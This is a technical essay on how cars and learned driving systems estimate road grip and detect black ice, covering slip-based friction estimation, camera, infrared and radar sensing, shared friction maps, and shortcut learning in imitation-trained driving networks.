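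A warning about ice can lead drivers to seek the feedback they otherwise lack. Luoma and colleagues interviewed 114 drivers who had just passed one of the Finnish warning signs. Some said it had made them look for signs of danger or test how slippery the road was. A sign that lowers speeds by only 1 or 2 km/h may therefore do more good than the lower speeds alone, because a driver who tests the grip finds out whether the warning was right.

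## How vehicles estimate grip

An automatic emergency braking system has to calculate a car's stopping distance. Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) note in *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals* that current systems assume the grip of a dry road to avoid braking unnecessarily. On ice with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, a car travelling at 80 km/h that starts braking 31 metres from an obstacle will hit it at about 75 km/h.

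A car could brake earlier if it could detect how slippery the road was. Cameras, lasers and radar can scan the surface before the tyres reach it. Wheel speeds, steering torque and acceleration reveal the grip only once the tyres are on that surface. Other vehicles and roadside weather stations can also send their measurements, sometimes from kilometres away.

### Estimating friction from the car's motion

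A driven wheel turns slightly faster than one that rolls freely, so software can estimate slip by comparing their speeds. When slip is small, the tyre's force grows in proportion to it. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to identify the road surface from how steeply force rises with slip.

Slip is tiny in ordinary driving. If a tyre's force rises by a quarter of its load for each per cent of slip, a front-wheel-drive car accelerating at 0.5 m/s² needs about 0.4 per cent of slip. At 80 km/h, the driven wheels are then turning about a third of a kilometre per hour faster than the car is moving. A difference of little more than a millimetre in radius between the front and rear tyres would have the same effect on the wheel speeds. Temperature, wear and tyre pressure also change the slope of force against slip, and *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* cites measurements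 in which the slope did not always correspond to friction.

Hariharan and colleagues' software distinguishes dry or damp roads from snow or ice while a car cruises at a steady speed, which is easier than estimating μ. They drove an electric car with winter tyres for about 20 hours on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, while an optical sensor recorded the true surface. For every four seconds of driving, the software calculated the ratio of front to rear wheel speeds, the amount of slip, its rate of change, and the forward acceleration. The rate of change of slip was the most useful measure. The software correctly classified 98 per cent of the dry or damp samples and 92 per cent of the snowy or icy ones.

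These percentages are probably too high. A new four-second sample began every tenth of a second, so neighbouring samples shared 3.9 seconds of data, and near-copies could end up in both the training and test sets. The researchers acknowledge this problem, and they also tried the software on separate drives, with encouraging results, but did not calculate its accuracy there. They left out wet roads, slush and changes of surface. Because they counted snow and ice as one class, the software may have learned to recognise the unevenness of snow, which would not help on smooth black ice. Its output also lags by about three seconds. A car at 80 km/h travels 67 metres in that time and may already have crossed an icy bridge.

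Grip is easier to estimate when a car is driven harder. Hsu's software could estimate friction from steering torque only once the tyres were using half of their available side force. In *Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing*, Oeltjen, Sobolewski and colleagues (2025) drove a one-tenth-scale racing car to the limit of its grip. Their software compares the speed and turn rate expected from the controls with those measured by lidar and motion sensors. A large difference means the car is slipping. The highest acceleration without slip, divided by gravitational acceleration (g), gives the friction coefficient.

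The software detected all 148 slips on tracks of tile, acrylic and cardboard, with two false alarms. Its detection times differed by an average of 0.4 to 0.6 seconds from when the slip became visible on video. The mean error in the friction coefficient, μ, ranged from 0.042 on tile to 0.139 on acrylic. All three surfaces had a μ of about 0.7 or more, so the experiment is weak evidence of how the software would perform on ice.

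### A friction map, step by step

FrictionMap works on a recording after the drive is over. It is therefore too late to help the car that made the recording, but other cars could use the result. It has five steps:

1. **Estimate the motion and forces.** An extended Kalman filter, which can handle curved relationships as well as straight ones, combines satellite positions, wheel speeds, acceleration, rate of turn, steering angle and engine torque. It estimates how the car moved and what forces acted on its tyres. A second pass then runs backwards through the recording, so that each estimate also takes account of what happened next.
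2. **Select the moments of high slip.** The software discards every moment at which a tyre's slip was below 15 per cent, because the tyre may then have had grip to spare.
3. **Calculate friction.** For the remaining moments, it divides the total horizontal force by the load: μ = √(F_x² + F_y²) / F_z.
4. **Keep the highest values.** It divides the road into 20-metre sections and keeps the five highest values in each, since the coefficient describes the largest force a tyre can exert.
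5. **Fill the gaps.** A Gaussian process, a statistical method for drawing a curve through scattered points, estimates friction along the whole route. Its margin of error widens where there are few measurements.

Suppose the front tyres together carry 8,200 newtons and are slipping while they brake with 700 newtons and push sideways with 400. The total force is √(700² + 400²), or about 806 newtons. Dividing that by the load gives a μ of about 0.10.

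In a simulated drive over patches of different friction, FrictionMap's estimates had a mean error of 0.050. Eight methods that estimate friction during the drive had mean errors from 0.103 to 0.288. Without the backward pass, which uses later data to revise earlier estimates, FrictionMap's error rose only to 0.059, so this use of later data explains little of its advantage. The simulated road was perfectly level and even, unlike a real one.

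Ordinary drivers rarely reach 15 per cent slip on dry asphalt but can easily do so on ice. Most measurements from normal traffic would therefore come from slippery roads, the places that matter most. This could also distort the map, because far from any measurement the Gaussian process defaults to the average of the values it has. If those all came from icy bridges, the map would show the dry road between them as icy too.

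### Sensors in the tyre and the sound it makes

Engineers can also attach strain gauges or accelerometers to the inside of a tyre to measure how the rubber deforms in the contact patch, without interference from the steering mechanism. Romano, Aamo and colleagues (2026), in *Lateral tracking control of all-wheel steering vehicles with intelligent tires*, write that such sensors can help estimate grip, tyre forces, pressure and wear. Most existing methods need extensive calibration and can be sensitive to small changes in operating conditions.

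A sensor in the tyre also spends most of its time away from the road. A wheel with a 32 cm radius has a circumference of about two metres, so a 12 cm contact patch covers only 6 per cent of it. A tyre of this size would need about 17 sensors to keep one in the patch at all times. The researchers expect the cost to fall, but their work is mainly theoretical and assumes a continuous signal. They prefer to put the sensors in the front tyres, which reach a change of surface first.

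A microphone is cheaper, and software can divide tyre noise into frequencies and learn which pattern belongs to which surface. Oeltjen and colleagues cite a 2014 method by Alonso and colleagues that identifies wet roads this way, and an earlier one by Kongrattanaprasert and colleagues for several road conditions. The approach should work better for wet asphalt and gravel, which people also recognise by ear, than for black ice. *Radar-Based Road Surface Classification Using Range-Fast Fourier Transform Learning Models* (2025) notes that acoustic sensors are sensitive to background noise. Even without that noise, a microphone would usually detect a surface only once the tyres were on it.

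### Judging the road from images

A neural network can learn to classify pictures of roads as dry, wet, snowy or icy. *Road Surface Condition Detection with Machine Learning* (2025) describes a test by Chang and Walker on 1,000 images from New York's roadside cameras. Their network recognised 75 per cent of the snowy scenes and 95 per cent of the snow-free ones. Two other groups added data from road weather stations, including temperature, which also helped the driver at the bridge, and reached more than 90 per cent for dry, wet, icy and snowy roads.

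A label such as "icy" covers a wide range of friction, so other networks predict friction as a number. Ojala and Seppänen (2023), in *Lightweight Regression Model with Prediction Interval Estimation*, trained a network on images from a windscreen camera to predict friction with a range of uncertainty. If a dark patch could be either water or ice, a car could choose a speed to suit the lower end of that range.

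In *Dense Road Surface Grip Map Prediction from Multimodal Image Data* (2024), Maanpää, Pesonen and colleagues predicted the grip at every point on the visible road. They drove 1,538 km in Finland with a camera, thermal cameras, lidar and an optical road sensor. For each image, they trained a network to match the road sensor's readings from the next 50 metres of road. The network could distinguish clear wheel tracks from the snow between them. Its predictions were significantly better when it combined the camera images with the thermal images and the strength of the lidar reflections. Most of the data came from dry, wet or snowy roads, so the network had fewer examples of ice to learn from.

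Whether 50 metres is enough warning depends on the road before the ice. If that road is dry, a car travelling at 80 km/h needs 31 metres to stop, which leaves 19 metres, or almost 0.9 seconds, to detect the ice and apply the brakes. If the car is already on ice with μ at 0.1, it can stop within 50 metres only if it is travelling at about 36 km/h or less.

In *Road Surface Friction Estimation for Winter Conditions Utilising General Visual Features*, Ojala and Alamikkotervo (2024) measured how accurately a neural network can estimate friction from roadside camera images. They used 48,791 images from 58 Finnish cameras and took the reference values from optical sensors at nearby weather stations. The test images came from stations not used in training. The network's mean error was 0.150 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 0.11 in the friction coefficient, since the sensors' values range from 0.09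 to 0.82. If the true values had been spread evenly, always guessing the middle of the scale would have given a mean error of 0.25. Some of the network's error may have arisen because a few cameras were up to 1.5 km from their sensor.

Sihvola also compared Finnish drivers' ratings with the classifications from road weather stations, and found no relation between them. The network's predictions clearly followed the sensor readings, which favours the network. But the drivers rated the road they had just driven along, while the network's predictions covered only the road in the picture, so we can't tell from these two results how much better the network is.

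### What distinguishes ice from water

Ice and water look transparent because they absorb very little visible light. They absorb much more in the near infrared, just beyond red. Water absorbs more than ice at a wavelength of about 1,450 nanometres, while ice absorbs more at 1,550. They differ because the molecules in ice are locked into a crystal, which changes the wavelengths they absorb. A sensor can shine both wavelengths at the road and compare how much of each returns. The ratio largely cancels out the effects of distance and of how dark the asphalt is.

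In *Near-infrared LED system to recognize road surface conditions for autonomous vehicles*, Zhang, Azouigui and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in a dark laboratory with three infrared lamps and a camera. Their software classified each point in the image separately.

| Surface | Points classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Water | 99.4% |
| Ice | 97.5% |
| Snow | 97.2% |
| Dry asphalt | 73.5% |
| Wet asphalt | 68.0% |

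The errors on asphalt were mostly harmless, because the system confused dry with wet. It misclassified only about 1.5 per cent of the wet points as ice.

The ice was about a centimetre thick, though, and black ice can be hundreds of times thinner. Light reflected from the asphalt crosses the film twice, so the fraction that survives is e^(−2kt), where t is the film's thickness and k is its absorption coefficient. For water at 1,450 nanometres, k is roughly 30 per centimetre. A centimetre of water absorbs practically all of this light, but a film of 30 micrometres absorbs only about 16 per cent, and thin ice gives a similarly weak signal.

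Distance is an even greater problem. In the experiment, the camera was 30 to 90 cm from the asphalt and could not detect the water beyond 30 cm. A sensor mounted 70 cm above the road and aimed 40 metres ahead views the surface at an angle of one degree. At this shallow angle, smooth ice or water reflects most of the light forwards, away from the car. The lamps were also too weak to use in sunlight, so Zhang and colleagues consider their system suitable only at night.

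A fixed roadside sensor avoids the shallow angle. Laser Focus World's *Laser system monitors slipperiness of roadways* describes one from the Finnish company Vaisala that points infrared lasers at a wheel track at 30 degrees or more and measures the thickness of water and ice. At 30 degrees, a sensor mounted on a car 70 cm above the road would measure the surface only about 1.2 metres ahead.

The University of Michigan's *Cars and planes could avoid hazardous ice and freezing rain* (2026) describes two sensors developed by Nilton Renno's team. One fires three infrared lasers. Water and ice absorb the first two beams differently, and the third helps to determine the size and number of water droplets. The other sensor lies flush with an aircraft's skin, and its microwave signal changes frequency when water or ice covers it. The team tested both on a small propeller plane and a business jet.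 The lasers might also detect black ice ahead of a car, but the microwave sensor detects only what is on its own surface. Use on roads is still a prospect, and a car's sensor would have to view the road at a shallow angle, a problem that clouds do not present. Renno and the university have a financial interest in the company that developed the laser sensor.

Polarised light can also help a vehicle detect water or ice on the road. Light waves vibrate in different directions, and a smooth film of water or ice reflects some directions more strongly than others, while rough asphalt mixes them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this method works best with the lamp and sensor on opposite sides of the patch of road, which is impossible on one car. A camera on the car can instead use light from the sky, when there is enough of it.

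Radar also works in the dark and in fog. Molecules in liquid water can turn to follow the electric field of a radio wave, but those in ice are nearly fixed. Water therefore reflects radar very differently from dry asphalt, while ice reflects it much as dry asphalt does. Vassilev, Kälvesten and Kalmnäs Drakenfors (2026), in *Remote Sensing of Road-Surface Condition Using a 77–81 GHz Polarimetric Radar*, found this low contrast between icy and dry surfaces. They still detected ice patches from a moving vehicle, with false alarms below 2 per cent, by combining changes in polarisation with the total strength of the reflection.

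Range is a problem here too. *Road Surface Recognition at mm-Wavelengths Using a Polarimetric Radar (2022)* reports ice detection with the beam tilted up to 45 degrees from vertical. At 45 degrees, a beam from a height of 70 cm reaches the road only 70 cm ahead. In *Recognition of Road Surface Conditions*, Auriacombe and Vassilev measured the faint radio waves that the road itself gives off, so they needed no transmitter. In their outdoor measurements, dry asphalt, snow, water and ice each had a distinct signature.

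Ice is usually rare, so most of a radar's ice alarms can be false even if its false-alarm rate is only 2 per cent. Even if the radar detected every icy patch, an alarm would be only 50 times more likely on ice than elsewhere. On a road where one patch in 1,000 is icy, Bayes' rule gives odds of 50 to 999 that an alarm is correct, so about 95 per cent of alarms would be false. On a freezing bridge where the chance of ice is one in 20, the odds become 50 to 19, and 72 per cent of alarms would be correct. A car with an ice sensor therefore still benefits from knowing about temperature, rain and bridges.

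### Combining the methods

Ice tends to look like water in ordinary camera images and like dry asphalt in radar data. A patch that appears wet on camera but dry on radar is therefore more likely to be ice than either reading alone would indicate. The car's motion can also rule out some possibilities. If the car has just braked firmly with little slip, any shine at that spot was probably water.

*Sensor Data Fusion Based Estimation of Tyre-Road Friction to Enhance Collision Avoidance* (Koskinen, 2010) describes a prototype from VTT, Finland's state research centre, that combined such evidence. The prototype was a passenger car with an infrared road sensor, a laser scanner, a polarisation camera, experimental tyre sensors and the usual motion sensors. It produced a reliable estimate of μ for about 90 per cent of driving time on asphalt, in various dry, wet, snowy and icy conditions, and those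 estimates were within 0.2 of the values from braking tests.

An error of 0.2 in the friction coefficient μ matters little on dry asphalt but much more on ice, because stopping distance is inversely proportional to μ. The table shows the stopping distance from 80 km/h that a car would calculate if it overestimated μ.

| Overestimate of μ | On ice (true μ = 0.1) | On dry asphalt (true μ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
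| None | 252 m | 31 m |
| 0.05 | 168 m | 30 m |
| 0.11 | 120 m | 28 m |
| 0.20 | 84 m | 25 m |

Suppose a car on ice chooses its speed so that it can stop within 50 metres. If it estimates μ as 0.3 when it is really 0.1, it will drive at 62 km/h instead of 36. If it then brakes for an obstacle 50 metres away, it will hit the obstacle at about 50 km/h. An error margin of 0.2 is small enough to distinguish ice from most wet asphalt, which would prevent the worst mistakes, but too large for choosing a speed on ice.

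The errors of 0.05 and 0.11 in the table match the averages for FrictionMap and the roadside camera network, but those averages cover all surfaces, and the errors on ice may differ. It is also hard to say how much accuracy has improved since 2010, because Koskinen compared his estimates with braking tests, whereas many recent networks are trained and tested against the same optical sensors. Maanpää and colleagues put the accuracy of such a sensor at 0.1 at best. A network that reproduced its readings perfectly could therefore still estimate twice the actual grip on ice with a μ of 0.1.

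Progress in what cars can sense is clearer. Koskinen wrote that the sensors of the time did not reach far enough ahead to cover long braking distances. Neural networks can now map grip in detail tens of metres ahead, using types of sensor that many self-driving cars already carry. Software can also detect some slippery roads from a car's standard signals while it is just cruising.

### Warnings from other cars and weather stations

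A car can avoid the problem of range if another vehicle has already measured the road. *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* proposes that connected cars share their friction estimates in a common database.

Sharing would also make up for how rarely a single driver notices ice. Suppose 200 cars cross an icy bridge one morning, and one in 20 brakes or turns hard enough to reveal the low friction. Together they provide ten measurements in a few hours. On average, though, 19 cars would cross without a warning before the first measurement.

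A shared grip value also needs a timestamp and some information about the car. Ice can melt or a salting lorry can pass within the hour, and a car with studded winter tyres may report more grip than one with worn summer tyres would have. A low value is more convincing when several cars report it, unless they all rely on the same faulty software.

Weather stations can give a warning before any car has slipped. The Wyoming Department of Transportation planned research that would use its road weather stations to predict black ice and warn drivers in real time. The Utah Department of Transportation sponsored a project that used ordinary and thermal cameras to find slippery spots, partly to support its system for local weather warnings. Sensors built into the road can detect ice directly, but *Nondestructive Detection and Early Warning of Pavement Surface Icing* (2023) describes them as slow to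 respond and not very durable.

Stations are also far apart, and a shaded bridge may freeze while the road at the nearest station stays wet. The readings are most useful as a starting estimate that the car can adjust with its own sensors. Drivers can use such warnings too, and the Finnish warning signs slowed them only slightly, but engineers can program a car to slow as much as the estimated grip requires.

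## What learned driving systems do with signals beyond vision

Engineers can write a rule that slows a car whenever its estimate of grip falls. Without such a rule, a learned driving system has to learn in training to slow down. Whether it does depends on which signals it receives and whether using them improves its performance in training.

### Imitation and trial

Most learned driving systems begin by imitating human drivers. A car records its sensor readings and its driver's actions several times a second. A training program feeds the recorded signals into a neural network, compares the network's steering and speed with the driver's, and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. Engineers then test the network on recordings they left out of training.

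A small mistake can take a system trained to imitate human drivers into situations that those drivers avoided. If the car drifts half a metre towards the kerb, its cameras show a view that few careful drivers recorded, and the next mistake may be larger. The system also copies the drivers' weaknesses. The Finnish drivers that Sihvola studied slowed by only 4 km/h when the forecast was poor, and a system that imitated them perfectly would do the same.

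Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, could produce a better driver than the teachers. The network drives a simulated car, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A score that penalised collisions on ice would favour slowing down early, provided the simulated ice behaved like real ice.

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents a driving model from the chipmaker Nvidia that is trained in two stages. The model first learns to imitate recorded driving and written explanations of it. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for good paths, sound explanations and agreement between the two.

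### What the networks receive

*A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, notes on a talk by Ashok Elluswamy, lists the inputs to Tesla's network as 30 seconds of video from seven cameras, maps and the route, motion data at 100 readings a second, and sound at 48,000 samples a second. The network has to turn these into the next steering and acceleration commands. By the figures in the notes, the video amounts to about 1.5 billion small image patches, while 30 seconds of any one motion signal is only 3,000 readings.

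Nvidia's model receives images from several cameras, a history of the car's motion and, optionally, text such as navigation instructions. It plans about the next six seconds of driving. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Alex Kendall of the British company Wayve agrees with a description of his system as one giant neural network between the sensors and the car's motion. He wants it to drive many kinds of car with different sensors. The network would have to work without any sensor that some of those cars lack, but nearly all modern cars measure wheel speed.

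Waymo's sixth-generation car has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of external microphones, according to Waymo (2024). This list doesn't show how much each sensor influences the driving.

Waymo uses microphones mainly to detect sirens. Waymo (2017) explained that a siren's direction matters because a car may pull over for an emergency vehicle behind it, but yield at a junction when the siren comes from ahead. Waymo (2026) adds that the microphones, placed around the dome on the roof, also help to detect railway crossings. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) notes that learned perception systems largely omit sirens from hidden vehicles and shouted warnings, because the datasets favour cameras, lidar and radar.

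Locating ordinary traffic by sound is harder than detecting a siren. In *AcousticBEV*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) mounted 32 microphones around the roof of a car in Delft and recorded vehicles within 30 metres while the car stood still or drove at 10, 30 or 50 km/h. They trained a network to locate the vehicles from a tenth of a second of sound, and counted an answer as correct if it was within 5° and 5 metres. The network's F1 score, which falls with both missed vehicles and false reports, was 47.7 per cent in scenes with at most one vehicle and 45.1 per cent with two or three. If misses and false reports were equally common, the network would find slightly less than half of the vehicles, and slightly more than half of its reports would be wrong.

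Older methods that involve no learning were almost as good as the network at judging direction alone, so its main advantage was in judging distance. Liu and colleagues also gave the network the car's speed to help it interpret sound, because wind and tyre noise grow with speed and can drown out other vehicles.

### How the car's own motion can mislead an imitator

A system that learns by imitating drivers can drive worse when given more information, such as the car's motion, because that motion predicts what the driver will do next without being the reason for it.

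Suppose a recording contains 1,000 moments, a tenth of a second apart, and the driver brakes for a pedestrian ten times, for one second each time. One network learns to repeat what the car was doing a tenth of a second earlier. It is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, so it makes 20 errors and scores 98 per cent. Another network detects pedestrians in the camera images and is wrong at one moment in 20, so it scores 95 per cent.

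The first network performs better in training and on held-back recordings. But on the road it never brakes for anyone, because at each step its own previous action was not to brake. The second network drives a little jerkily but stops for the pedestrians, as long as its errors are scattered.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give a similar example. A network sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. It learns to brake only when the light is on, and thus mistakes an effect of braking for its cause. A network that cannot see the dashboard drives well.

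They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Two networks of the same design learned to drive from overhead images, but only one also received a record of the car's past positions. That network had the lower error on recordings held back from training, 0.834 against 0.989. When driving in the game, however, it covered about half the distance and had almost twice as many collisions, an average of 6.5 against 3.4. The number of collisions varied widely, but the difference was in the direction the theory predicts.

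The same shortcut would cause problems near a frozen bridge. A driver's speed a tenth of a second ago predicts the present speed almost perfectly, except when the driver lifts off the accelerator because of the shade and a low temperature reading. A network that learned to continue at the same speed would miss that change, but this would add very little to its training error.

### Planning with the cameras switched off

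In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found signs of this shortcut in well-known research systems. They used nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings in which 73.9 per cent of the driving is straight ahead. A small network with no camera input planned paths about as close to the human driver's as the best camera systems did, using only the car's speed, acceleration, direction and a command such as "turn left".

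They then altered the inputs to one camera-based driving system, VAD. The table shows the average distance between VAD's planned path and the human driver's actual path over the next three seconds.

| Change to the input | Average distance from the driver's path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| Artificial snow over the images | 0.45 m |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 m |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m |
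| Reported speed raised by half | 3.20 m |
| Reported speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

Halving the reported speed produced almost exactly half the error of setting it to zero, as would happen if the network mostly multiplied that speed by time.

Li and colleagues consider such sensitivity to speed a serious safety risk. Some of it is reasonable, since any planner needs to know how fast the car is going, and a person with a broken speedometer would also make mistakes. The test with blank cameras is stronger evidence of a problem, because losing sight of the road should ruin a driver's plans, yet it added only nine centimetres to VAD's average error. Average error misses some of the damage, though, since the share of planned paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5 to 3.7 per cent.

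All of these tests are open-loop, meaning that the network plans a path but never drives it, so an early mistake cannot lead to a later one. *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared open-loop planning with simulated driving. The model received one front camera image and a text description of the car's speed and its last three seconds of motion. Removing the image raised the open-loop planning error by 7.1 per cent and lowered the safety score in simulated driving by 14.6 per cent. In one scene with a stationary car in the road, the model slowed down with the image and drove on without it.

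Small differences between the conditions in this experiment may mean little. The model collided in 76.6 per cent of the simulated runs even with a clear image, so its collision rate had little room to rise. Severely blurring the image did more harm than removing it, and one way of scrambling its contents raised the score by 8 per cent. The gap between planning and driving, however, agrees with the video game experiment.

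### Remedies for the shortcut

The simplest way to keep a network from depending on a signal is to drop it at random during training. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes how Waymo's ChauffeurNet, an early imitation system, did this with the car's past motion.

De Haan and colleagues instead trained a single network that could work with any selection of its inputs. They then looked for the selection that gave the best driving, either by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in revealing situations. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) relies on knowing in advance that the previous action is the signal that misleads the imitator. Its method needs no test drives during training, which matters if the learner is a real car. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the network towards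 what matters in the image.

Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, split the network's planning into two branches. One plans from the surroundings without the car's speed, the other includes the speed, and a third part merges the two plans. When they set the reported speed to zero on nuScenes, VAD's average error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres and the new network's from 0.47 to 4.08. (VAD's starting error differs from the one in the table because they tested another version.) The new network does better in both conditions, but its error still grows almost ninefold. In a driving simulator, the same false reading cut the new network's share of successful runs from 19 to 6 per cent and VAD's from 17 to 3 per cent.

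In a few cases, engineers can prove that a signal will mislead the learner. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, worked on robot arms. A large model proposes a movement, a person sometimes takes over, and a small network learns to add the correction:

correction = person's movement − proposed movement

If the small network also receives the proposed movement as an input, it can cancel that movement by outputting its negative. It then has to learn the person's whole movement from scratch, and more data does not help. When Guo and colleagues withheld the proposed movement from the network, two hours of human corrections raised a robot's success rate at plugging a connector into a socket from 10 to 53 per cent.

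They nevertheless call the wider problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) also describes shortcuts as an open challenge in self-driving.

Removing all motion signals would be a poor solution for slippery roads, because they show when the tyres are slipping. A network could instead receive only the difference between expected and measured motion, which Oeltjen and colleagues use to detect slips. This difference is close to zero in ordinary driving, so it gives the network little to copy.

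### Teaching vision with feel

A driver who has skidded on a shaded bridge may slow down at the sight of the next one. Engineers can train a robot to make a similar connection:

1. The robot's camera photographs the ground ahead.
2. The robot crosses that ground and records how it responded.
3. Software finds the same patch of ground in the earlier photograph and labels it with the measurement.
4. A network learns to predict the measurement from the photograph alone.

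*How Does It Feel?*, a 2022 paper by Castro and colleagues, applied this idea to an off-road vehicle and used the vehicle's shaking as the measurement. The network also received the vehicle's speed, since the same ground shakes a faster vehicle more. Predictions from images let a robot prepare for ground before reaching it, but legged robots can also adapt by feel, without images, once they are on it. Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in 2021 on simulated ground with varying friction, and a second network estimated the conditions from the robot's recent movements.

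*TACOS* (2026) reviews several ways to measure how the ground responds to a robot. One system compares the commanded speed with the speed the robot reached, and another uses the current its motors draw. Wellhausen and colleagues measured the ground under each footstep of a walking robot and labeled those spots in earlier images. Such labels are sparse because a robot only tests the ground where it steps. Some researchers extend a label to everything that looks similar, but ground that looks the same may not support the robot equally well.

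Several of these measurements would fail to detect black ice. A car that crosses an icy bridge at a steady 80 km/h reaches the speed its software commanded. If the label depended only on reaching that speed, the bridge would get the same label as a dry road, and the network would learn that dark, shiny bridges are safe. Drivers may learn the same false lesson from uneventful crossings.

Engineers could avoid this by using an uneventful crossing only to set a lower bound on μ, as a driver does with a gentle brake test. They would assign an exact value only to crossings in which the tyres approached their limit. Maanpää and colleagues avoided the problem by labelling their Finnish images with an optical road sensor, which works even at a steady speed.

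*Seeing Through the Feet* (2026) uses vision to train a robot's sense of feel, rather than the reverse. A model that understands images and text estimates the friction, stiffness and roughness of pavement, sand, mulch, grass and stones from their appearance. A second network is trained on these estimates to recognise the same properties from the robot's own movements, which is useful when something blocks the camera. The paper notes that the ground's appearance does not determine whether a robot can cross it. The image model would probably give black ice the values for wet asphalt, and the second network would then learn to associate the feel of ice with good grip.

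### Controlling a slide

A car also needs to stay under control if it reaches the ice too fast. In 2019, Spielberg and colleagues at Stanford trained a network to predict how a car would respond to its controls, using a short record of the car's recent motion and control inputs. After training on data from dry roads and snow, the network made predictions that suited whichever surface the car was on, without a separate estimate of friction.

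The record of past motion helped Spielberg's network, although similar records harmed networks that imitate drivers. Spielberg's network had to predict the car's response, which depends on its recent motion and controls, whereas an imitating network has to predict the driver's next action, which is often caused by something outside the car.

Drifting is a harder test of control. The driver deliberately lets the rear tyres slide through a bend and balances the car with the steering and the accelerator. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network trained to do this by reinforcement learning in simulation. The training ran many simulated cars in parallel and randomly varied the simulation's properties so that the network could not depend on one set of conditions. The network then controlled a real one-tenth-scale car as it drifted in circles,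 changed direction and followed paths of varying curvature.

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limit*, trained a drifting network either from scratch or from expert demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning. Both methods worked on circular and figure-of-eight courses, even with noisy signals, though the tests used a digital copy of a small car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the learner controls the car indirectly, by choosing how sharply it should turn and adjusting the friction coefficient in a conventional tyre model to compensate for the model's errors.

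Results from small cars carry over only partly to full-size ones. With the same friction coefficient, a similar slide takes a car one tenth of the size about a third as long, because the time grows with the square root of the length. In that respect the small car is harder to control. But its tyres on a smooth floor may behave quite differently from winter tyres on melting ice. The small car is also already sliding on purpose, whereas a driver on black ice first has to notice that the surface has changed.

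### Ice and gravel in training

Ordinary recordings contain little driving on ice. nuScenes consists of 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five and a half hours. If one hour of driving in 1,000 took place on ice, a dataset of that size would contain 20 seconds of driving on ice.

Large fleets do not have this problem. According to the notes on Elluswamy's talk, Tesla's fleet can supply 500 years of driving a day, or about 4.4 million hours. At the same rate, 4,400 of those hours would be on ice. If the tyres came close to their limit in one twentieth of that time, Tesla could collect 220 informative hours every day. Those hours are hard to find because most of the driving is what the notes call "boring". Tesla collects recordings when particular triggers occur, and antilock braking at low deceleration would be a good trigger for ice.

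Engineers can simulate as much icy road as they want, but they have to get its friction right. Many newer simulators learn from recordings of real roads. If the original driver drove gently, a simulated road with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1 and one with a μ of 0.8 can both reproduce the recording. The two roads behave differently once the driving system being trained brakes harder than that driver did. If it tries to brake at 5 m/s² from 80 km/h, it stops in 49 metres on the road with good grip but needs about 250 metres on the icy one. Recordings of gentle driving alone can't show which friction value is correct.

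Varying friction at random in simulation, as in the drifting experiments, keeps a system from relying on a single wrong value. But if friction is unrelated to how the road looks, a shaded bridge is no more likely to be icy than any other stretch, so the system can learn to react to a slide but not to slow down before the bridge. To teach anticipation, the simulator has to put ice where it forms on real roads, along with the frost, shade and temperature that go with it.

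How often a hazard appears in the simulator also matters. Suppose engineers put ice on half of the simulated freezing bridges to give the learner more practice, although the true share is one in 20. If a dark sheen is five times as likely on ice as on a wet road, seeing one would mean an 83 per cent chance of ice in the simulator, but only 21 per cent on a real bridge. The car might slow down too much and too often unless the engineers corrected for the difference.

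Gravel is easier to learn from recordings, because cars use much of its grip in ordinary bends and the recordings therefore show how much there is. It is harder to simulate. A simulator that treats gravel as asphalt with a lower μ will get the longer stopping distance roughly right, but it will leave out the stones that pile up in front of a locked wheel. Antilock brakes would therefore never lengthen a stop in that simulator, although they did in Forkenbrock's tests on crushed limestone.

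Nvidia's model does not model the tyres when it plans a path. It describes the path by the car's acceleration and the path's curvature, then calculates the positions assuming that the car goes exactly where it points. At 60 km/h on a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the planned path moves 5.6 metres to the side in two seconds. With a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.1, the tyres could move the car only about 2 metres, so it would end up a lane's width outside its path. The model could still learn to plan a lower speed on ice, but the calculation does not rule out paths the tyres cannot follow.

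### Reasoning about a cold bridge

Models that combine images with language offer another way to anticipate ice. Text about winter driving often warns that bridges freeze before the rest of the road, so a model trained on such text may be able to apply this fact without having trained on examples of skidding. To do so, it needs the temperature and recent weather as inputs, and its reasoning has to affect the car's speed.

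Before Nvidia's model plans a path, it generates a short explanation that links its decision to something in the scene. In difficult cases, its planning was up to 12 per cent more accurate than that of a version that only planned paths. The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about two metres.

The explanations the model learned from are not well suited to black ice. Nvidia's rules allow annotators to cite weather and visibility, but all the evidence must come from the short stretch of recording before the decision, which would exclude rain from the previous evening. The standard reasons for adapting speed to the road are features such as curves, slopes and bumps. Engineers could work around this by adding the thermometer reading and a weather report to the model's text input.

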